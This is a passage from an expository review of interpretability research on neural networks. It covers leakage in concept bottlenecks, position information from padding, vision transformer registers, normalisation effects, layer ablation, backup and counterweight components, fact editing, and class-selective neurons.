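Direct supervision makes a part of the network carry the required information, and a narrow channel keeps other information out. Joint concept bottlenecks have supervision but no narrow channel, so they learn their concepts but also leak other information. Restricting the "count" module to adding up probabilities narrows the channel without adding supervision, and this raised the module score only to 0.28. Without supervision, a narrow channel can also carry the wrong information. If the "black wings" score had to be 0 or 1 but there were no concept loss, the most useful thing for it to encode would be the species.

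A bottleneck that is trained independently and has rounded concept scores can't leak in the sense Parisini and colleagues measure. They found CTL scores close to zero for such networks on every dataset they tried. Accuracy is low when important concepts are missing, so the design suits tasks that experts can describe almost completely. When the concepts are nearly sufficient, even ordinary bottlenecks may work well. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 20 labelled attributes, Almudévar and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck revealed only 1.4 per cent of the unlabelled information, and that correcting concepts worked almost equally well with every method.

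Part of a network can also gain a function during training from how later layers use it. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept loss, but repeatedly replaced the activations of chosen neurons with true concept values while training the layer that read them. The neurons' own activations then began to predict those concepts. Given one image with a concept and one without, the concept's neuron was more active for the first about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

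Modules can also learn the jobs they were designed for. This mostly happened in a network Berlot-Attwell describes for marking objects in images, although one module became a preprocessing step. In the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, programmers write most of the operations by hand, and training supplies only the recognition of objects' attributes and the translation of questions into programs. A hand-written "count" can't turn into "filter" during training, but the system can't learn a new kind of operation either. This restriction didn't reduce accuracy on the artificial scenes of the CLEVR dataset, where the system did better than the leading module networks and learned a new colour from 100 images with 93.9 per cent accuracy.

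## Layers put to uses their designers did not plan

A component can do exactly what its equations say and still acquire another function during training. Its output can carry information that nobody planned to put there, as the concept scores did, and later layers can learn to use it. Because the component still performs its intended function, nothing looks wrong. To find the additional function, researchers have to change the component and see what else changes.

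### Position from the edge of the image

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter applies the same weights everywhere and covers only a few neighbouring pixels at a time, so researchers expected it to detect what is in an image but not where. A three-by-three filter centred on a border pixel reaches past the edge of the image, so engineers usually surround the image with zeros. They add this zero padding to keep the output as large as the input.

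A one-dimensional example shows how the zeros reveal position. The input is a row of seven pixels, all equal to 1, and the filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours. The table shows what happens when three layers apply this filter in turn, with padding.

| Layer | Values at the seven positions |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| First | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Second | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
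| Third | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is the same everywhere, but after three layers each value shows how far it is from the nearer edge. Without padding, all the values in a layer would be equal. A lopsided filter, such as one that adds each pixel only to its left neighbour, gives different results at the two ends, so a network can also distinguish left from right.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether trained networks contain position information. They froze VGG16 and ResNet-152, two networks trained to classify photographs, and trained a probe on the networks' activations to output a picture that gets steadily brighter from left to right. The probe was a single convolution without padding, and the target picture was the same for every image. The table gives the rank correlation between the probe's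 output and the target, where 1 is perfect.

| Input to the probe | Photographs | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Activations of VGG16 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Activations of ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A black image contains no clue to location, so the position information must have come from the networks. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first of five blocks of layers to 0.66 for the last, as one would expect if the information spreads inwards from the border.

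When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG16, the correlation on photographs fell from 0.74 to 0.38. When they added padding to the probe that received only the image, the correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.27, and to 0.40 with a border two zeros wide. Adding padding is the better test, because removing it also shrinks the output of every layer. Without padding, the last convolution in VGG16 would produce a 2 by 2 grid instead of a 14 by 14 grid for an image 224 pixels wide, which leaves less information of any kind.

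The same problem affects the test of whether networks need the position. Islam and colleagues trained VGG networks from scratch with and without padding. On segmentation, where the network labels every pixel with the object it belongs to, the score was 23.1 per cent with padding and 12.3 per cent without. Segmentation depends on fine detail as well as position, so the loss of position may explain only part of the drop. Comparing tasks gives better evidence that networks learn to use the padding. Both the VGG network trained on segmentation and the one trained on classification had padding, but the probe's correlation was 0.98 for the first and 0.74 for the second.

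In *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues followed this up with a much larger study of padding. They report that networks without padding don't encode position at all, and that position information can improve or harm performance, depending on the task.

### Stripes in the last layers

Many image networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel (the output of one filter) over the whole image. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) explains how information about location can survive this step, even though one would expect averaging to erase it. Networks encode location in which channels respond. If one channel responds to wheels near the top of an image and another to wheels near the bottom, the two averages still show whether a wheel was near the top or the bottom.

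In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe what may be another way to keep location information through pooling. When they drew the incoming weights of each neuron in a network's last convolutional layer as a small picture, they saw horizontal stripes in neuron after neuron. The pattern was so uniform that they first took it for a bug. The weights vary from top to bottom but hardly from left to right, so the neurons respond to the vertical arrangement of features. For example, a filter that detects sky in its top row and grass in its bottom row responds when the sky is above the grass, and that response still contributes to the average after pooling.

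Petrov and colleagues hypothesise that late layers, usually thought of as recognising objects, also learn to preserve vertical position, which pooling would otherwise destroy. To rule out a bug, they rotated every training image by 90 degrees. The horizontal stripes in these layers' weights became vertical, so the stripes reflect how photographs are laid out. When they removed the global pooling, so that the final layer received each location separately, the stripes disappeared in a simplified network and in two of three standard architectures, but remained in VGG19.

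Another result fits less well with the hypothesis that the stripes preserve position. When the researchers pooled only along each row, the final layer still received the vertical position, so the stripes were less necessary. They disappeared from the last convolutional layer, but the layer before it still had clear ones, which Petrov and colleagues call surprising. The network also pools between earlier groups of layers, which might be why. Their experiments show that the choice of pooling affects the weights, but they didn't test the effect of removing the stripes from a trained network, so their explanation of what the stripes do remains a hypothesis.

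### Storage in the background

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It usually adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and collects information about the whole image. One would expect a patch's token to describe that patch.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates why a method for locating objects did poorly with DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, after working well with its predecessor. It reports that about 2 per cent of DINOv2's patch tokens had activation vectors with roughly ten times the norm, or length, of the others. These tokens were mostly in uniform background areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

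Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what they contained.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the patch is | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |

The high-norm tokens had lost much of the information about their own patches but contained far more than other tokens about the aircraft or car in the picture, although this second difference was small on ImageNet. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve global information.

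If so, a network with somewhere else to store this information should not store it in patches. The researchers trained new networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, which start from learned values and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared, and the registers had the high norms instead. With one register, a probe on it identified aircraft with 71.1 per cent accuracy, close to the 73.3 per cent for high-norm patches in a network without registers. For DINOv2, the object-finding method located an object correctly in 55.4 per cent of images in one dataset, up from 35.3 per cent. Segmentation improved by 1.3 points. In OpenCLIP, another network, registers removed the high-norm patches but made object finding slightly worse.

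This experiment shows that the behaviour can move to other tokens, but not that later layers use the stored information, which a probe can't show either.

### A memory or a constant?

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high-norm tokens to a small set of neurons. In OpenCLIP the tokens appear after the feed-forward part of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active at those positions. The researchers selected ten such neurons from the early layers, copied each one's highest activation to a patch of their choice, and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the chosen patch, and they could also produce it at several patches arranged in the shape of a heart. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

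They used this to add a register to an already trained network by appending a token of zeros and moving the high activations there. This raised DINOv2's score on the object-finding task from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, almost as high as the 56.2 per cent of a version trained with registers.

Moving a high norm onto a patch also erases what the patch contained. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, can misclassify an object if someone has written the name of a different object on it. The writing caused misclassification 50.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 7.5 per cent when Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with writing, about the same as when they painted over the writing in the image.

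In an appendix, they tested what happens without any high-norm tokens. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent, so the network depends on these tokens. They then gave every attention head one additional key k′ and value v′, which changes its output for a query q to

(Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ + exp(q·k′/√d) v′) / (Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) + exp(q·k′/√d))

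where d is the length of the keys. For k′ and v′ they used the average key and value of the added register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent.

The additional key and value are the same for every image, so they can't store information about any particular one, although the query still determines how much weight the value gets. For this network and task, then, the high-norm tokens matter because they add a constant to the attention output, and the network doesn't need them to hold image-specific information. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for an earlier proposal by Sun and colleagues that registers act mainly as biases, which are constants added to a layer's output.

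The two interpretations may apply to different networks. Darcet and colleagues ran most of their probes on DINOv2, while the test with constant keys and values used OpenCLIP. In a DINOv2 trained with four registers, Jiang and colleagues replaced all four with one token built from their largest activations. This token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with that of the four registers, so they think the registers may do more than hold large activations.

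*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines how general the phenomenon is, but counts the 2 per cent of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. Every model therefore has outliers, and counts as free of the problem only if they resemble its other tokens. Designers have meanwhile made registers a standard part. *ViT-5* (2026) includes four by default, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between the images in a sequence, then keeps them for later tasks instead of discarding them.

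### Small activations behind a normalisation layer

Many neurons in the feed-forward parts of language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the layer's nonlinear step to

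SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x lists the inputs to all the neurons and the multiplication is entry by entry. A feature that uses one neuron passes almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over several neurons shrinks, so (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06).

On its own, the new step made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but a model with it performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers then added layer normalisation after the step, expecting this to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. Performance returned to the level of an ordinary model.

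Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list and divides the result by its standard deviation. Leaving out its learned scale and shift, it turns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) back into (1, −1, 1, −1). It turns (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). As vectors, both results have length 2, whereas before normalisation one was six times as long as the other. More generally,

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

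because the softmax divides every entry by the same number and the normalisation cancels that division. In the softmax, active neurons suppress the others through this shared divisor. Part of the suppression is therefore visible only to researchers who inspect the activations before normalisation, and later layers never receive it.

Elhage and colleagues measured how many neurons seem interpretable at first glance. Some of them read the passages of text on which a neuron was most active and decided whether a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and didn't know which model it came from. With the new nonlinear step and extra normalisation, the share of neurons that met this standard rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in models with 64 layers. A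 16-layer model with the extra normalisation and an ordinary nonlinear step scored about halfway between the ordinary and fully modified models, so the new step wasn't responsible for all of the gain.

They conjecture that the normalisation restored performance, at least in part, by letting the model "smuggle" superposition through in small activations. To look for signs of this, one of them hand-sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the normalisation, the examples that activated the neuron weakly were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. But this was an informal check of one neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which.

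The algebra shows that normalisation can restore a suppressed pattern, and performance recovered, as the conjecture predicts. However, normalisation often improves training for other reasons, including the one the researchers added it for. A more direct test would be to delete the small activations from the trained model and see whether its performance drops again.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measurement too, because it considers only the strongest activations. A neuron may respond to one thing when it is very active and to many things when it is slightly active, and the conjecture is that the hidden features are in those weaker activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) left the model unchanged and extracted features from its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a list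 of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported that a description of a model's computation in terms of its feed-forward neurons can be as sparse as one that uses these dictionaries. If so, ordinary neurons may be more useful for interpretation than the earlier work assumed.

### Why batch normalisation helps

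With batch normalisation, researchers disagree about why the component's intended job is useful. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the mean of each neuron's outputs y over the batch and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

ŷ = (y − mean)/σ and z = γŷ + β

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization* (2015) and used it to match the best image classifier of the time with 7 per cent of the training steps. They attributed the speedup to reducing internal covariate shift, which is the change in the distribution of a layer's inputs when training updates the layers before it. The layer has to keep adapting to these changes, and batch normalisation was supposed to help by keeping the distribution stable. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) repeated this explanation as an established fact.

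Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the idea that batch normalisation helps training by stabilising the distributions of layer inputs. They trained three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added after every normalisation layer to make the distributions unstable again. The noise had a non-zero mean and its distribution changed at every training step, so the mean and spread of each layer's inputs kept changing.

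The noisy version trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the version without normalisation, whose distributions were more stable. Batch normalisation therefore speeds up training even when it doesn't keep the distributions stable. The experiment doesn't show that instability is harmless in general, because adding the same noise to the network without normalisation stopped it from training at all. One could still argue that batch normalisation helps a network tolerate the shift instead of reducing it.

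Santurkar and colleagues also measured the shift in a way closer to the training process. They calculated a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated the gradient again. The two gradients were often less alike with batch normalisation than without it. They should have been more alike if batch normalisation protected a layer from changes in the layers before it. In a network of 25 linear layers, the two gradients were nearly the same without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it.

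Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so a gradient remains a good guide over a longer step and training can use larger steps. They measured a smoother loss in networks with batch normalisation, and proved a bound on the gradient at a neuron's outputs. If g is the list of gradients for a batch of m examples without normalisation, the squared length of the gradient with it is at most

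(γ²/σ²) (‖g‖² − (Σ gᵢ)²/m − (g·ŷ)²/m)

The subtracted terms come from the normalisation. Adding the same amount to all of a neuron's outputs, or stretching them all around their mean, changes nothing after normalisation, so the gradient has no component in either direction. The bound also depends on the factor in front, which is a quarter when γ = 1 and σ = 2. If γ is much larger than σ, the bound allows larger gradients than without normalisation. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a version of this result and says that the smoothing occurs "in certain situations", such as when γ is smaller than σ.

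Santurkar and colleagues found that other ways of normalising also made the loss smoother and improved training about as much, although the distributions shifted more than they did without normalisation. This is further evidence against the original explanation. It is weaker evidence for their own explanation, because smoothness and faster training could both result from some other effect of normalising.

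Later work suggests a possible effect of this kind in residual networks, whose layers add corrections to a running total, as transformer layers do. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) reviews the debate and describes one explanation, that batch normalisation makes most of these corrections small at the start of training. On this account, the network then behaves like a much shallower one, which makes its loss smoother.

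## Whether a job sits in one layer

Many trained residual networks keep working when researchers delete some of their layers. This casts doubt on statements such as "layer 12 looks up the city", which assume that a particular layer does the job. Such a statement can mean four different things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim about a layer | Test |
|---|---|
| The information is readable there | Train a probe on the activations |
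| The layer writes it | Compare the activations before and after the layer |
| The network relies on it there | Remove or replace the layer's output and see whether the answer changes |
| Changing it there changes behaviour | Edit the layer's weights and check the answers |

A probe can read information from a layer's output even if that layer didn't add it. Suppose layer 12 of a transformer adds the information that a sentence is about Paris, and layer 30 uses it. The residual connections carry the sum of earlier layers' outputs forward, so a probe can read "Paris" after every layer from 12 to 29, although layers 13 to 29 neither added nor used it.

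### Deleting layers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained an image classifier with 110 layers in 54 residual blocks. They deleted one block at a time without retraining, so that the block's input passed straight to the next block. This did not noticeably raise the error, except when they deleted one of the few blocks that shrink the image. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, deleting any single layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network's error also rose only gradually as they deleted more blocks or swapped more random pairs of blocks, even though swapping can put late processing before early processing.

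Their explanation is that a residual network contains many paths. With two blocks, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Data can pass through or skip each block, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks leaves about one path in a thousand, yet the error was still around 20 per cent. Counting paths can't fully explain this, because some paths matter more than others. A simpler possible explanation is that most blocks make small corrections, so the blocks after a deleted one still receive nearly their usual input. In VGG, deleting a layer gives the later layers entirely different input.

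Transformers have residual connections too. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) summarises earlier work in which language models still performed well when layers were skipped or neighbouring layers were swapped, except at the beginning and end of the network. In one study, removing half the layers had little effect on a multiple-choice test of knowledge but a larger effect on mathematics. Csordás and colleagues therefore concentrated on mathematical problems, where they expected the layers to depend on each other most.

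They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and measured how much this changed the contribution of each later layer:

‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the later layer normally adds to the residual stream, and c′ is what it adds when the earlier layer is missing. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later contributions a great deal. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but still affected the model's predictions about as strongly. A layer can therefore matter to the output even if hardly any other layer depends on it.

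But when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later positions, layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token and doesn't compute results for later tokens to use. As further evidence, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to the activations at each depth. Its predictions began to approach the final ones at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later positions.

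If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the last, longer problems should need later layers. To test this, the researchers calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect e:

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

For three layers with effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6 (about 1.7). With the effects in the opposite order, it is 14/6 (about 2.3). The score did not rise for harder mathematical problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning, but this evidence is limited because the test used only 20 examples at each level of difficulty. In the same study, small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows it.

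Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. The researchers take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. If so, several layers of the larger model may share a job that one layer does in the smaller model. However, the maps compare the information that layers contain, and two layers can contain similar information but compute it differently.

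The layers that matter least also vary between kinds of model. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the skipping test to protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. In most of these models, late layers again had little effect on later computation. But the models that don't generate sequences one token at a time also had a stretch of early layers with little effect.

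### What the next layer removes

Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B tended to write vectors pointing partly against the running total, as if to erase some of it. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the contributions of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens, and report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers oppose the one immediately before them in particular. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while those of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions. If two contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first.

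That average combines very different responses. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer by a linear map and looked at its response in the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. The responses clustered around −1, which cancels the previous layer's contribution completely, and 0.5, which adds half as much again.

In OLMo 7B, the pattern began to appear only about a fifth of the way through training, so it is learned. GPT-2 and the Phi models didn't have it, so it isn't a general property of transformers.

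A layer can therefore write information that a probe directly after it could read, but that is largely gone one layer later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. Their results fit this idea, but they say they did not test it.

Experiments that changed the first layer's contribution showed that the second layer responds to it. Doubling the contribution made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the similarity positive in some layers, so the second layer there supplied part of what was missing. Such responses make ablation results hard to interpret.

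### Backups and counterweights

Researchers can measure a layer's contribution to the score of the model's preferred token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score when nothing else changes. The total effect is how far the score falls when researchers replace that output and let all later layers respond. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual statements and found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the later layers.

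Suppose that component A adds 3 units to the score of the right answer and the rest of the network adds 7, for a total of 10. A backup component adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 units when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score from 10 to 9, so the measured effect of ablating A is 1, although A had supplied 3. Removing only the backup has no effect. The two separate effects add up to 1, but removing both components lowers the score by 3.

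A different mechanism can produce the same ablation result. Suppose there is no backup, but a later component subtracts two thirds of whatever A adds. The intact score is then 7 + 3 − 2 = 8. Without A there is nothing to subtract, so the score is 7, and ablating A again lowers the score by 1.

| Components removed | Score with a backup | Score with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
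| A | 9 | 7 |
| The backup or counterweight | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 7 |

An experimenter can tell a backup from a counterweight by removing the other component while A is intact. The score stays the same if the removed component was a backup and rises by 2 if it was a counterweight.

McGrath and colleagues found signs of both. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention in layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward parts normally lowered the score of the preferred token, but lowered it less when the attention part that promoted it was ablated. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the response came from the feed-forward parts.

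This model developed backups even though it was trained without dropout, which had been proposed as one explanation for them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself occasionally damages components, which would have a similar effect.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair often comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Its evidence includes a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the correct person's name. The paper proposes a law for how heads respond to ablation. Seven of the heads it could test obeyed the law, and all seven were counterweights of this kind. A counterweight is active all the time, so this explanation doesn't require the model to have a mechanism for handling damage that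 never occurs in normal use. The paper also cites Rushing and Nanda, who attributed part of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a component can shrink the running total, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

Both mechanisms can occur in the same network. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads one by one from the small language model Pythia-410M. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. The backup heads responded more strongly, while other heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

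Backups are hard to find by removing one component at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and earlier research on the name circuit had identified three primary heads and eight backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup only 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the three primary heads were removed raised this to 94 per cent. But that method requires knowing which heads to remove first, and testing every pair would take 10,296 ablations.

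### Where a fact is and where to change it

If feed-forward layers store facts, researchers might correct a model's error by changing the weights where the fact is stored. An editing method called ROME takes this approach. Its developers chose which layer to edit by averaging the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching, over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts the best place to edit an individual fact.

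Causal tracing starts by adding random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original feed-forward outputs at one position in a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that returns, so if the probability of "Seattle" rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5.

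To measure editing, they used ROME to make the model give a new, false answer by changing one weight matrix in a chosen layer. The rewrite score compares the probability p of that answer before and after the edit:

(p_after − p_before)/(1 − p_before)

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits to a layer should work best on the facts that tracing locates there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers and six billion weights, completes correctly. The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME is normally used to edit this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Across the tested layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

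These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the poor result at the last layer probably accounts for much of the effect of layer choice. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all combinations, layer choice explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most on a task that closely resembled it, in which the model learned to give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

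ROME could therefore change facts at layer 6 even when tracing located them elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20. The network with two multiplications shows why this is possible. If its weights are 2 and 3, doubling either one changes the output from 6x to 12x, so a successful edit doesn't tell us which layer did the tripling. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that a change in one layer of GPT-J can override information from other layers.

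They conclude that the two methods answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the answer. Tracing was also a useful guide to position, because it highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

This reply creates a problem for studies that locate a behaviour in a layer and then confirm the location by editing that layer. A successful edit shows that the behaviour can be changed there. To support a claim that the behaviour depends especially on that layer, researchers would also have to show that similar edits elsewhere work less well. Hase and colleagues tested only two fairly small models on short factual prompts in English, so results may differ for other kinds of knowledge.

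### Class-selective neurons

Researchers also assign jobs to single neurons. If a neuron in an image classifier is most active for pictures of dogs, it is tempting to call it a dog detector and assume that the network uses it to recognise dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. They measured a neuron's selectivity by

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

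where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Earlier studies had removed selective neurons from trained networks, with conflicting results. In one of them, removing a selective neuron lowered accuracy on some classes, not always the one it responded to most, and raised it on others, so overall accuracy often stayed the same. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training instead, using the loss

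classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. Twenty networks were trained at each value of α, each from a different seed. The table shows the effects of discouraging selectivity in three kinds of convolutional network.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Up from 51.57% to 53.60% |
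| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Down by 0.5% |

Encouraging selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest setting, and eventually brought it down to about 25 per cent. So these networks could classify images well with much less selectivity than they normally learn, and increasing it did not improve their accuracy.

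A network could lower this score without becoming less selective overall by spreading its response to dogs over several neurons. The information would then be the same but in different coordinates, as with a matrix inserted between two layers. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted sums of neurons. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed.

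As with the slow module of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the experiments show that a network can do without strongly selective neurons, but not that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) also reports that networks with less selectivity handled blur and noise better but were more vulnerable to images altered to fool them.

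Selective neurons may matter mainly early in training. Ranadive (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, reports that they appear in the first few passes through the data and then become less common. Removing them during this early phase harmed the network. Discouraging selectivity early also interfered with training, but discouraging it later had little effect on final accuracy. The early interference is hard to reconcile with the improvement in ResNet18, since Leavitt and Morcos included their penalty in the training loss. The type of network or the strength of the penalty may explain the difference. If Ranadive is right, the selective neurons in a finished network are partly left over from early training, when they were more useful.

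## What unexpected solutions prove about claims of layer function

Gradient descent often finds solutions that nobody designed. Most of the bracket networks that Wen and colleagues trained solved their task without an attention pattern resembling a stack, and on Sudoku the slow module of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model held a developing solution instead of a plan. Cases like these suggest a general argument:

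1. The loss constrains a network's output, not what each layer does.
2. Many internal arrangements produce the same output.
3. Training does not reliably choose the arrangement that people expect.
4. Common tests do not tell the arrangements apart.
5. Therefore, a claim about a layer is unsupported if it rests only on the layer's design or on the appearance of one component.

The conclusion is about evidence, so an unsupported claim may still be true. Each premise is also open to an objection that limits the argument's scope.

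### What the loss leaves open

A loss on the output can leave open how the layers divide the work, as in the network with two multiplications. But it still restricts the layers indirectly. In a network without residual connections, every layer has to pass on the information the answer depends on, because later layers can't recover what an earlier one has deleted.

The architecture can add its own restrictions, as in a single layer of linear attention, and designers can add a loss on the layer itself, as in concept bottleneck models. The remaining freedom therefore varies between networks. These restrictions often determine what information a layer has to carry, but rarely how the layer computes it or what else it carries.

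### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list candidate explanations and check each one. They define an explanation as an algorithm together with the part of the network that carries out each of its steps. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of evidence.

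Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. One way to build XOR from simpler logic gates is

XOR = (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

but other combinations also work, so correct answers don't show which gates the network uses or where they are.

The researchers tested two common strategies. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. They listed the circuits in the network, deleted everything outside each one, and kept those that still computed XOR without errors. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for gates that fitted its neurons. A gate fits a neuron if a threshold separates the activations for which the gate should output 1 from those for which it should output 0.

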